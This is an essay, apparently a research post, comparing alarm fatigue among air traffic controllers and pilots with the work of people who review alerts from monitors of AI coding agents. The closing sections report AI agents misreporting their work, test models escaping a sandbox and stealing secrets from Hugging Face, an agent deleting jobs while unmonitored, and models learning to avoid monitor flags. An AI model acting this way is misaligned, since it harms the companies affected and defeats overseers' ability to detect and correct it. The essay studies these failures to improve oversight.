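A controller who does nothing after an alert may have missed it or correctly judged that the aircraft are safe. Two military jets flying in formation set off a Conflict Alert because they are close together on purpose. A helicopter may set off an alert by flying low on a route its pilot agreed with the controller in advance. Allendoerfer and colleagues considered it correct to take no action on such alerts, although the controller still had to look at each one and decide whether it needed a response.

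The share of alerts that controllers answer is therefore a poor measure of the cry-wolf effect. The table below shows three invented facilities. Controllers at A and B respond equally well to true alerts, but B has twice the share of false ones. C has the same mix of alerts as A, but its controllers ignore many of the true ones.

| Facility | Share of alerts that are false | True alerts answered | False alerts answered | All alerts answered |
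|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 95% | 10% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 95% | 10% | 44% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 10% | 45% |

B and C have almost the same overall response rate, but only C's controllers are failing to respond to real danger. Telling the two apart requires knowing which alerts were true. Response times are similarly hard to interpret, because a delay may be a mistake in one encounter and good judgement in another.

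Allendoerfer and colleagues checked whether any of the 1,573 Conflict Alerts and 480 MSAWs ended in an operational error, in which a controller lets an aircraft come closer to another aircraft or to the ground than the rules allow. None did, so there is no sign that controllers' silence caused harm. This is reassuring about the typical alert, but the sample was too small to rule out rare failures. If one Conflict Alert in 1,000 led to an error, a sample of 1,573 would still have about a one-in-five chance of containing no errors. At that rate, the 36,705 Conflict Alerts in the full records would contain about 37 errors.

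Collisions are far rarer than that. These facilities would have had about six million Conflict Alerts, at the rate they recorded them, during the 38 months covered by the NTSB's letter, which describes one collision. So a study of a few hundred alerts was unlikely to include a case like El Cajon.

The NTSB's letter, by contrast, is based on accidents, so it contains almost nothing about the many true alerts that controllers handled well. Its cases show that attentive controllers can miss an alert, but not whether this happens more often at facilities with more false alarms.

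### What the radar tracks showed

The FAA also funded researchers at the company Alion and at New Mexico State University to study the causes of nuisance Conflict Alerts, using the data that Allendoerfer and colleagues had collected. The funding appears to have led to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), which tested directly for a cry-wolf effect.

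They used radar tracks to work out whether the two aircraft in each alert were really about to come too close. They counted a change in either aircraft's path as a response and measured how long it took. The final version of the study, published in a journal the same year, covers 495 alerts at five en route centres. About 45% of the alerts were false.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no sign that these controllers ignored more true alerts or answered them later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. These centres therefore resembled facility B in the table above, and the researchers saw no need for major changes to the alert software.

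This is better evidence on the cry-wolf effect than the overall response rates, because it separates true alerts from false ones. It could still miss a modest effect, because each centre contributed only about 99 alerts on average, about 54 of them true. If controllers at one centre answered 90% of true alerts and those at another answered 80%, samples of that size often wouldn't show a clear difference. The centres also differ in traffic and airspace, which could hide an effect of false alerts or make one appear where there is none.

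On average, 55% of the alerts at the five centres were true. In the laboratory study by Getty and colleagues, most people responded quickly as long as at least 39% of warnings were true, so a large cry-wolf effect at the centres would have been surprising. The centres' results are little help in predicting what controllers would do if only one alert in 100 were true.

En route centres are also a special case because their alerts are silent, whereas the controllers in the El Cajon and Guam cases had audible alarms. Tower controllers spend much of their time looking out of the window, so they depend more on an alarm, and learning to ignore it may do more harm in a tower than in an en route centre.

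### Why the two teams gave different advice

Allendoerfer and colleagues told the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, while Wickens and colleagues thought the software could stay largely as it was. They disagreed partly because they defined a useless alert differently. Suppose two aircraft are on course to come too close, and a controller tells one to turn. An alert sounds before the turn shows up on radar. Allendoerfer and colleagues would count this alert as unnecessary because the controller was already dealing with the problem. Wickens and colleagues could count it as a true alert with an early response, which they saw as good anticipation. The estimates of 87% and 45% for en route Conflict Alerts therefore measure different things.

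The two teams also defined a response differently. If a controller told a pilot about nearby traffic and neither aircraft changed course, Allendoerfer and colleagues counted a response but Wickens and colleagues did not. If a pilot turned without any message from the controller, the turn would show on radar, so Wickens and colleagues could count a response where Allendoerfer and colleagues did not.

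Later papers have made these definitions harder to follow. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) described 62% of Conflict Alerts and 91% of MSAWs in en route control as unnecessary. In the 2007 study, those were the shares of alerts that received no response, while the shares judged unnecessary were 87% and 97%. Quoting the lower figures as false-alarm rates assumes that every unanswered alert needed no response, but some controllers may have missed an alert and avoided an incident by luck.

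Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledged that their data didn't show how nuisance alerts affected controllers' performance. They inferred desensitisation from studies in other fields, including hospitals and driving. One of these studies found that anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of alarms in operating rooms. But that figure has the same weakness as a controller's response rate, because many of the alarms may not have needed a response.

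Controllers may be less vulnerable than people in some of those studies because they watch the radar for conflicts themselves and use the alert as a second check on their judgement. A controller who has learned to distrust Conflict Alerts may still turn two aircraft apart after seeing them converge. But watching the radar doesn't help when the controller has overlooked the conflict, which is when the alert matters most.

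If Wickens and colleagues are right, the FAA may still have good reasons to cut nuisance alerts, because each one interrupts a controller even if it doesn't change how the controller responds to the next. In an experiment by Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), which Ruskin and colleagues cite, controllers performed worse when imperfect automation gave false alarms and when it missed events. The evidence from working controllers is stronger for cutting nuisance alerts to save attention than for cutting them to prevent a cry-wolf effect.

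### Alerts that are almost always false

A more extreme case comes from West Africa. Diack, Blundell and Li, in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts, the equivalent of the US Conflict Alert, that one system raised between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed them and found that only two were true. The other 313, or 99.4%, were false. (The paper gives 99.99%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

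Most of the false alerts came from a fault in how the system combined two sources of position data. In 229 cases, it showed one aircraft as two and then warned that they were about to collide. Another 29 alerts warned of conflicts between positions where there were no aircraft. The remaining 55 involved two aircraft that were safely apart, and many of these arose because controllers had closed an aircraft's electronic record before it left their airspace.

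No incident followed any of the alerts. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers used other, more accurate tools to anticipate conflicts. Of the 26 controllers they surveyed, 19 said the false alerts increased their workload and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the situation. Nineteen said they usually analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply silenced it.

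The most worrying result in the study is that seven people silenced a safety alert without analysing it. However, the question was about false alerts, and a controller may recognise one immediately when the screen shows two labels for the same aircraft, so silencing that alert is reasonable. The danger is that the habit might carry over to true alerts. There were only two true alerts in 11 months, which is too few to show whether it did.

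The alerts were also infrequent, at about one a day. Controllers at busy American facilities received far more. The low rate may explain why most of the surveyed controllers still analysed each alert, even though they knew that nearly all were false. They might not do the same with 100 a day.

### Reports from controllers

The clearest description of desensitisation comes from the incident reports that Ruskin and colleagues collected. A controller saw a low-altitude alert for an aircraft flying at 6,000 feet on a route with a minimum altitude of 6,400 feet. The controller assumed the alert was erroneous because aircraft at safe heights often set it off in that area. The controller accepted responsibility for knowing the altitudes, but wrote that receiving erroneous alerts "does desensitize us". The mistake was also partly due to misremembering the minimum altitude, so better training might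 have prevented it even if the false alerts had continued.

Another report describes a controller who ignored an alert for a different reason. The software issued an alert for a landing aircraft to abandon its approach because the runway was occupied. The controller let it land, explaining that the other aircraft had already cleared the runway. According to the colleague who filed the report, following the alert was mandatory, but the crew had thought it was optional. Reducing false alarms wouldn't necessarily correct that misunderstanding.

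Ruskin and colleagues also classified the 370 reports using signal detection theory. They recorded a miss by the controller if, for example, the controller noticed a problem only after the software raised an alert. They recorded misses in 88 of the 195 reports involving Conflict Alerts and 59 of the 139 involving MSAWs. In many of these cases, the alert worked as designed by pointing out a problem the controller had overlooked, so a miss does not necessarily mean that the controller ignored an alert.

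The reports can't show how often any of this happens. Controllers file them voluntarily and are more likely to report a serious event than a routine nuisance. The reports attribute 36 misses but only 17 false alarms to the software, which is very unlikely to reflect the real ratio. In interviews, three former controllers all complained of too many alarms, and one recalled Conflict Alerts and low-altitude alerts sounding 100 times a day.

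Together, these studies make it plausible that nuisance alerts sometimes lead a controller to dismiss a true one. They don't show that this is common, and the best direct test found no sign of it. But they don't rule out the effect either, especially where true alerts are very rare or where people rely on sound.

### A study that would settle the question

A better study would look only at true alerts about conflicts that the controller hadn't already begun to resolve. Researchers would need radar tracks to check whether the danger was real, and voice recordings to rule out an earlier response. They could then compare how often and how quickly controllers responded when false alerts were common and when they were rare.

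Such alerts are scarce. Detecting a fall in the response rate from 95% to 85% would take about 140 in each group. In the whole sample that Allendoerfer and colleagues analysed, only about 100 Conflict Alerts came before the controller's first response, and some of those were probably false. A field study would therefore have to cover many facilities for months, or much longer if true alerts were as rare as in West Africa.

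The FAA could test whether false alerts make controllers less responsive by introducing software that reduces these alerts at different facilities on randomly chosen dates. Researchers could then compare each facility's responses before and after the change. Comparing facilities only with each other isn't enough, because those with many false alerts may also have heavier traffic or less experienced staff. Using different dates would make it easier to separate the software's effect from changes that affect all facilities at once, such as the season. The software would have to leave the timing and appearance of true alerts unchanged, since either could affect responses.

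Simulations could supply cases that are too rare to study in the field. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed having controllers handle planned conflicts while researchers track their eyes. A controller who keeps looking at an aircraft before the alert probably knows about the problem, while one who looks only afterwards probably learned of it from the alert. Researchers could give one group alerts that were true half the time and another group alerts that were true one time in 100, then present both with the same overlooked conflict. Controllers would have to work under these conditions for many shifts before the test, because a few hours of false alarms may not change habits that took years to form.

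## Whether pilots follow the most urgent alerts

Grading alerts helps only if people obey the top level. Resolution advisories (RAs), the upper level of TCAS alerts, are a good test because they are rare and urgent, and they tell the pilot exactly what to do. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, cites a large short-haul airline that received about one RA every 6,500 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flew 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years, too rarely for many pilots to have grown tired of them.

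International rules require pilots to follow an advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger their aircraft, even if they can see the other aircraft. In practice, pilots often respond late, weakly or not at all.

### A year of European radar recordings

Michalski and Drozdowski analysed 12 months of EUROCONTROL radar data, covering more than nine million flight hours over western and central Europe (*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, 2022). Aircraft automatically report each advisory to ground radar stations, so the researchers could compare it with what the aircraft then did. They left out advisories shorter than eight seconds, which might not have given pilots time to respond. Of the remaining 1,176 first advisories, they couldn't score 144 that only ruled out certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages don't include those speeds.

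They scored the other 1,032 in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory required. By this test, pilots followed 38% of advisories, responded too weakly to 24%, moved in the opposite direction in 34% and overdid the manoeuvre in 4%. The 38% became widely known after Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) reported it in a magazine article, *What's Going On Up There?* They developed Method B later, after readers commented on the results.

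Method A does not account for how the aircraft was moving when the advisory came. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the pilot gets a TCAS advisory to level off. If the pilot takes the allowed five seconds to react and then slows the climb by about 480 feet per minute each second, the rate assumed in the design of TCAS, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the advisory. Method A can score this as a move in the opposite direction, although the pilot is following the advisory. Of the 348 responses it scored as opposite, 315 were to level-off advisories.

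Method B allows for the pilot's reaction time, the aircraft's initial vertical speed and how quickly that speed can change. The table shows the share of advisories that pilots followed under each method. The 12-second columns include only advisories still active at that point.

| Type of advisory | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
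| Climb | 22% | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| Descend | 25% | 31% | 34% | 31% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 42% | 68% | 69% | 68% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 44% | 58% | 62% | 57% |
| All scored advisories | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |

The 38% is therefore a poor estimate of how many pilots obey. Many of those who failed Method A at eight seconds were still changing speed, and the share who passed rose to 55% four seconds later. Under Method B, another 31% of pilots were responding in the right direction at eight seconds, but too weakly. Only about 10% had not responded or had moved the wrong way.

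The results for climb and descend advisories are more worrying, because pilots followed at most about a third of them under either method. These advisories usually demand a larger change than levelling off. When crews in level flight received a climb advisory, only two of 22 followed it under Method B, and 15 did not respond at all. Extra time didn't help much. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds, 20 had still not responded after 12 and two had started to move the wrong way. For the other 13, the advisory had ended.

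Radar data updates only every four seconds, so it is imprecise for judging a response that should take seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski wanted recordings from the aircraft to settle which method is better.

Some crews could not follow the most urgent alerts because their TCAS would not have given them any. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 1.4% had no working TCAS for more than five minutes. In another 0.6%, TCAS was set to give only the lower level of alert. Michalski and Drozdowski believed that most crews in this second group had selected the wrong setting, which is easy to overlook because the display still shows nearby traffic.

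### How far apart the aircraft passed

To find out whether compliance made a difference, Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The table gives their results for climb and descend advisories, with responses scored by Method B.

| Advisory | Response | Average vertical distance | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
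| Climb | Followed | 625 feet | 2 |
| Climb | None | 297 feet | 17 |
| Climb | Opposite | 129 feet | 1 |
| Descend | Followed | 393 feet | 5 |
| Descend | Weak | 336 feet | 3 |
| Descend | None | 250 feet | 9 |
| Descend | Opposite | 69 feet | 1 |

The pattern is what one would expect if following the advisory helps, but pilots followed it in only seven of these cases. In one case where pilots did not respond, the vertical distance between the aircraft was 24 feet.

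Level-off advisories show no such pattern. Under Method A, aircraft whose pilots responded "opposite" to an advisory to level off from a climb ended up 872 feet apart vertically on average, compared with 615 feet for those whose pilots followed it. The larger separation doesn't mean that disobeying is safer. TCAS often gives this advisory to pilots who are already about to level off, so even a late response usually left plenty of room.

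### Advisories that pilots may not need

Many resolution advisories concern aircraft that are a safe distance apart. In *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, Olszta and Olson (2011) examined 36,689 advisories from around Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Dallas and Southern California. In about 66%, the aircraft passed roughly 500 feet apart vertically, which is normal in the United States when one pilot is flying on instruments and the other visually. Another 7% involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart, which is normal when both pilots are flying on instruments.

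Olszta and Olson wrote that people may consider these advisories a nuisance. TCAS has a vertical threshold of at least 600 feet, so two aircraft flying level 500 feet apart can trigger one. These advisories are nuisance alerts rather than false alarms, because TCAS is working as designed when it issues them.

Even so, Olszta and Olson cautioned against simply removing these advisories. If one of two aircraft 500 feet apart suddenly climbs or descends, the pilots have very little time to react, and an advisory shows them in advance which way not to go. Most of the advisories also demand little of pilots; when both aircraft were flying level 500 feet apart, 90% only required the pilot to keep the current vertical speed within limits.

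About 15% of the advisories issued at normal spacing told the pilot to climb or descend, and these made up about 11% of all advisories. Olszta and Olson put climb and descend advisories at about 35% of the total, so roughly three in ten of them were issued at normal spacing. A pilot who ignores a climb advisory may therefore be right that there was no danger. But the pilot has only seconds to decide, and a wrong guess could cause a collision.

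### Other estimates of compliance

Earlier radar studies produced higher figures than EUROCONTROL's. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite an American estimate of 41% compliance with climb advisories and 59% with descend advisories, and a European estimate of 59% for both types combined. In their own analysis of 80,955 American encounters, pilots responded to 56%. They counted a response if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although these advisories call for 1,500. A pilot could meet that standard without meeting either of EUROCONTROL's, so the gap doesn't show that American pilots comply more often.

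Londner and Moss also simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters. They estimated a higher risk of a near-collision when they gave each encounter its own probability of a pilot response than when they used the average for all climb and descend advisories. This was because pilots were generally less likely to respond when responding would do the most good. Using an average compliance rate can therefore make TCAS look safer than it is.

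Pilots complied much better in a flight simulator. Pritchett and Fleming had airline pilots fly in busy traffic arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgement. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory was active, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. In the other 32%, they must have been out of compliance for about 11% of the advisory on average, or about two seconds of a 20-second advisory. Most of the failures in the radar data were much larger. However, pilots in an experiment about traffic may be unusually alert, and the two studies measured compliance differently.

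Pilots' own reports give a lower rate of disobedience. EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 3,800 pilots, of whom 1,387 recalled at least one resolution advisory in the previous five years. From their answers, EUROCONTROL estimated that pilots had not followed about 11% of advisories. Other sources it considered gave estimates from 1%, based on a keyword search of European incident records, to 35%, based on 2011 flight data. Pilots may not remember a slow or weak response as a failure to follow the advisory, or may not want to report it.

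Failures to follow these alerts are overrepresented among the worst incidents. EUROCONTROL examined 90 serious incidents in which aircraft flew too close together en route. In two of the seven most severe, a crew had not followed a resolution advisory, and only luck prevented a collision.

### Why pilots don't follow an advisory

The best evidence on causes comes from the pilot survey, case reports and experiments, and it is much stronger for some explanations than for others. The EUROCONTROL radar study did not investigate causes.

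**Pilots who don't follow an advisory most often say they had the other aircraft in sight.** According to EUROCONTROL, this reason accounted for more than 70% of the advisories that pilots disregarded without a valid reason. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a one-page summary of the survey, gives a figure of 45% for all the advisories that pilots did not follow. American guidance, unlike the international rules, lets pilots disregard an advisory if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay safely clear.

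A pilot can see another aircraft and still not know what it will do next. EUROCONTROL describes a business jet that was descending to land when its crew received a TCAS advisory to climb. The crew could see a small Cessna and kept descending, without noticing that the Cessna was descending too. The aircraft passed each other at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. If the crew had followed the advisory, the aircraft would have been more than 250 feet apart vertically.

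But visual contact can't explain every failure. Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where visual contact should matter less because aircraft approach each other faster and are harder to spot. Above about 29,000 feet, pilots followed only 14% of climb advisories under Method A.

Pilots may not follow an advisory because they think it is unnecessary or disruptive, but the evidence for this is indirect. Londner and Moss found that pilots responded to 45% of climb and descend advisories while approaching parallel runways, compared with 62% elsewhere. TCAS often alerts unnecessarily on these approaches, but pilots can also often see the other aircraft, and climbing would mean abandoning the landing. We can't tell from the data how much each of these reasons contributes to the lower response rate. No one has shown that pilots who receive more unnecessary advisories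 become less likely to follow the next one.

Pilots were also reluctant to reverse direction. They responded to only 29% of advisories to climb while descending or to descend while climbing, compared with about 71% of the others. Part of this gap may come from how the test defines a response, since an aircraft already climbing at 400 feet per minute passes without any change.

**The pilot misreads the advisory.** There is good evidence that wording caused mistakes. An older version of TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which didn't specify whether to increase or reduce it. The correct response was always to reduce the rate of climb or descent, but EUROCONTROL reports many cases in which pilots increased it. This was the most common advisory, making up as many as two-thirds of the total. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". In the later radar study, Method B found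 almost no opposite responses to level-off advisories. This suggests that the new wording is clear, though the study did not compare responses before and after the change.

A pilot can also understand an alert but doubt its advice. In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, the crew of a Boeing 777 received a TCAS instruction to descend through the altitude of a small jet climbing below them. The captain saw the jet on the traffic display and feared that descending would bring the two aircraft closer. The crew levelled off instead, and the aircraft passed 100 to 200 feet apart vertically and half a nautical mile apart horizontally.

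*Characterizing Pilots' Interactions* (Coso, Fleming and Pritchett, 2011) likewise found from incident reports that traffic information affects whether pilots agree with an advisory and comply with it. But changing the traffic display in Pritchett and Fleming's simulator made no significant difference to compliance, though their training programme did improve compliance.

The survey offers little evidence that pilots fail to follow resolution advisories because they are surprised, though this sounds plausible for an alert that comes once in several years. If surprise were a major cause, pilots should follow more of the advisories that come after a traffic advisory. They recalled a traffic advisory before 80% of the resolution advisories they followed and 76% of those they didn't, a difference that EUROCONTROL considered insignificant. However, pilots were recalling events up to five years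 old, and a warning seconds earlier may not remove all surprise.

### When the controller says the opposite

The worst known failure to follow a resolution advisory happened on 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were on course to collide at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

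The Tupolev's crew knew about the TCAS advisory to climb, because the co-pilot pointed it out. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller then repeated the instruction to descend. The Tupolev kept descending, and the Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advisory to descend. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

German investigators blamed the controller's late action and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending. They also found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had two conflicting urgent instructions from sources they had reason to trust. Their training and manuals had not made it clear enough which to follow, and a more noticeable alert would not have solved that problem.

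TCAS also failed to reverse its advisories, because the version then in use would not do so while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, which can happen when both descend. In version 7.1, the designers stopped assuming that everyone would obey the top-level alert. According to EUROCONTROL, this version detects when one aircraft isn't following its advisory and reverses the instruction to the other, but only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest.

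Conflicting instructions have caused trouble in cases other than Überlingen. In three of the seven incidents that EUROCONTROL describes in detail, a crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes a simulator programme in which pilots received conflicting information from TCAS and a controller. The pilots became more likely to comply with the TCAS advisory when the two conflicted.

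### Scoring each response afterwards

Airlines can now use flight recordings from their aircraft to check how crews responded to each resolution advisory. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, written with EUROCONTROL and now in its third edition, gives them a common method. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA* (2023) reports that the guidance treats the pilot's response as the single most important factor in how well TCAS performs.

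The method, which is the basis of Method A, scores each response as followed, too weak, opposite or excessive. Excessive responses matter because a pilot who climbs too far may create a conflict with a third aircraft. Airlines have more precise data than the radar study did, but an analyst still needs to check how the aircraft was moving when the advisory came, because otherwise a prompt response may look like disobedience.

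Advisories are rare enough that an airline could score its crews' response to every one. At one advisory every 6,500 flight hours, an airline with 100 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would have about 46 to score. By including those that ended safely, it could learn whether its crews respond badly without waiting for an accident. Michalski and Drozdowski urge airlines to give crews feedback on their responses and take corrective measures where necessary.

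Airlines rarely publish their results, so it is hard to tell how much this has improved compliance. Airlines also have to ask crews why they responded as they did, because the score doesn't show the reason. A crew that misheard the advisory can get the same score as a crew that saw the other aircraft and decided to ignore the advisory, but the two crews need different training.

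## Whether aviation findings apply to people who review AI

Controllers and pilots get alerts about aircraft they are already watching or flying, but a person who reviews AI agents usually learns that a session exists only when the alert arrives. This difference is the biggest reason to be careful about applying the aviation results to AI reviewers, though reviewers also have some advantages, such as more time to check.

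### How OpenAI reviews its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described the monitor it runs over the coding agents its staff use. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026), the monitor is a language model that reads the full record of each session, including every message, the agent's written reasoning, and each command with its result. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it categorizes what it found and assigns a severity level. If something looks wrong, the system alerts OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams, who investigate.

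IT Brief Australia reports that in five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from tests in which staff provoked bad behaviour. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an AI scheming against its developers.

That is six or seven alerts a day. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, OpenAI's monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. At that rate, the invented company would get about 50 a day from its million daily sessions. Grading probably explains much of this low rate. Shapiro reports that OpenAI calls some problems common, such as agents misreporting what they did, though each affects less than 1% of traffic. A problem in just 0.1% of 20 million sessions would affect 20,000 of them, so most such cases must have been graded below moderate.

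The monitor flagged every problem that employees reported independently, and found others. Catching what employees report is a fairly easy test, because they mostly report what they happen to notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet say how much the monitor misses in real use.

### What changed after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the monitor did not run on those tests. But an internal team had seen an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet as early as late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board. In the Julian accident, a controller likewise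 did not pass on a warning to the people who had become responsible.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different one.

OpenAI's alerts now page researchers and security engineers directly. For the most severe alerts, the people paged must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so an agent no longer keeps running just because a reviewer can't decide. Pilots often fail to follow resolution advisories despite an even stricter rule, so OpenAI's rule alone won't guarantee a response. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down the activity in severe cases without waiting for a person.

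### How few alerts reach people at Anthropic

Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of AI agents, and it has published more about what happens to flags before they reach a reviewer. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic they checked. A second stage then discarded 95% of the flags from one monitor, and a summarising tool passed about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. In all, researchers read about 50 session records a week. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next report, also gives a figure of about 50 a week for the summer.

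Fifty alerts a week is about seven a day, close to OpenAI's rate, whereas one former controller remembered alerts sounding 100 times a day. On these figures, neither company floods its reviewers with alerts, because software filters out nearly everything before it reaches them.

The software may also discard true alerts. Anthropic's first stage flagged two incidents in which a model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a person. Anthropic thinks the second stage dropped them because it focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. When the company inserted five test records into a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four. Five records are too few to tell whether it usually catches half of such cases or nearly all of them.

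Reviewers who receive so few alerts have to rely heavily on the absence of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong, but alerts may be absent only because the activity wasn't monitored. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's main monitor reads 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic, so it would probably miss a single harmful exchange there. The same commentary describes an agent that deleted many jobs while running outside the monitoring system, and says staff found out because the jobs were gone.

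Anthropic has also published figures on how rare serious incidents can be. After learning that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which an AI model then reviewed. The search found only the four incidents the company already knew about, or one per 120 million records. If people had reviewed the 9.2 million records instead, they would have read about 2.3 million for each incident.

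### Controllers, pilots and AI reviewers compared

The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each difference on the aviation results, especially the finding that false alerts did not make en route controllers ignore true ones.

| | Controllers | Pilots | AI reviewers | Effect on the aviation result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Conflicts are rare, but about 55% of alerts were true in the best en route study | Most US resolution advisories came at normal spacing | Serious incidents can be rarer than one in 100 million records | Less reassuring: a cry-wolf effect is more likely |
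| Time to act | Often about a minute | 15 to 35 seconds | From seconds to days | More reassuring when there is time to check, irrelevant when there is none |
| Independent view of the situation | Yes, on radar | Partly, through the window and on the traffic display | Usually none before the alert | Much less reassuring: ignoring a true alert does more harm |
| Learning the truth afterwards | Usually within minutes | Usually within a minute | Often late or never | Less reassuring: wrong dismissals go uncorrected |
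| Agreement on what counts as harm | High, because rules set minimum distances | High, though pilots may doubt the danger | Often low | Less reassuring: more alerts will seem false |
| Whether the watched system can change its behaviour | Aircraft don't try to avoid alerts | Aircraft don't try to avoid alerts | Yes, through training or by working around the monitor | Less reassuring: past accuracy is a poorer guide |

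The most important difference is that controllers have an independent view of the traffic. They often act before a Conflict Alert appears, so a controller who has stopped trusting the software can still prevent many collisions. If a person reviewing an AI dismisses an alert about a stolen private key, there may be nobody else looking at that session. So even if people reviewing AI ignored true alerts no more often than controllers do, each ignored alert would be more likely to end in harm.

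This difference also makes the en route study harder to apply. Wickens and colleagues counted many early turns as good responses, and those turns came from controllers watching the radar. Reviewers can't respond early to something they haven't seen, so their response rate depends entirely on what they do after the alert.

Reviewers may be less likely than pilots to be misled by their own view of the situation. Some pilots ignored a resolution advisory because they could see the other aircraft, then misjudged where it was going. A reviewer has no such impression before the alert arrives. The reviewer can also check the alert against the session record, which should weaken any cry-wolf effect. But part of that record is the agent's own account of its work, which can be wrong, and a reviewer who reads only a summary sees only what the summarising model included.

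The person who gave the agent its task knows things the reviewer doesn't, such as whether they asked for the deletion. Asking that person is probably the reviewer's closest equivalent to looking at the radar in aviation.

The time available to respond to an alert varies much more than in aviation. An agent can delete a database in seconds, before anyone could read an alert. In the Hugging Face case, the agents regained internet access on 8 July and first took secrets from the company's servers on 11 July, so a reviewer who got an alert on the first day would have had at least two days to investigate before the theft.

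Controllers and pilots soon see whether two aircraft passed safely. A reviewer who decides that an agent had a good reason to read a password file may hear nothing more, whether or not the agent later leaked the password. Each dismissal then feels correct. People who never find out about their mistakes can't learn from experience which alerts deserve more attention.

Reviewers may also disagree about whether an alert was true. Aircraft must stay a set number of feet or miles apart, but Turan's three simulated reviewers agreed only moderately on which of an agent's actions were safe. In a real example, Anthropic considered the deletion of computing jobs a clear violation of what the users wanted, yet its own filter had ranked the deletions too low to show anyone.

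Finally, a model, unlike an aircraft, may learn to avoid behaviour that its monitor flags if the company penalises that behaviour during training. Anthropic modified one of its classifiers for this reason before using it in training. If a model has learned to avoid flags, the monitor's past record can overstate how well it works, because the misbehaviour that remains may be the kind it doesn't detect.

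### The closest match in aviation

Most of these differences suggest that the American en route study is a poor guide. The West African controllers are a better match on base rate. They received about one alert a day, nearly all false, and most of those surveyed said they still analysed each one. Reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic see a few more alerts each day, so they may well keep reading them too.

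Aviation and AI review differ in what a false alert looks like. Most of the West African false alerts came from a known fault that controllers could recognise on the screen, though AI reviewers have something similar in alerts caused by testing. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic accidentally ran its contractors' chats without the filters that block dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that when a model later searched those chats, it marked 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the 1,197 came from deliberate testing, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found no concerning misuse among those 62.

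Alerts set off by authorised tests of an AI agent are accurate but concern something people are doing on purpose, like the Conflict Alerts that military jets set off by flying in formation. A reviewer who sees mostly tests may start to assume that the next alarming record is also a test. Labelling authorised tests would help, as long as an agent can't get its own actions labelled as tests.

### What security analysts do with their alerts

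Security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's computer networks for intruders, are a closer comparison to AI review than any cockpit or control room. Like AI reviewers, these analysts usually start from an alert, check it against records, and may never learn whether they were right. The intruders also change their methods to avoid detection.

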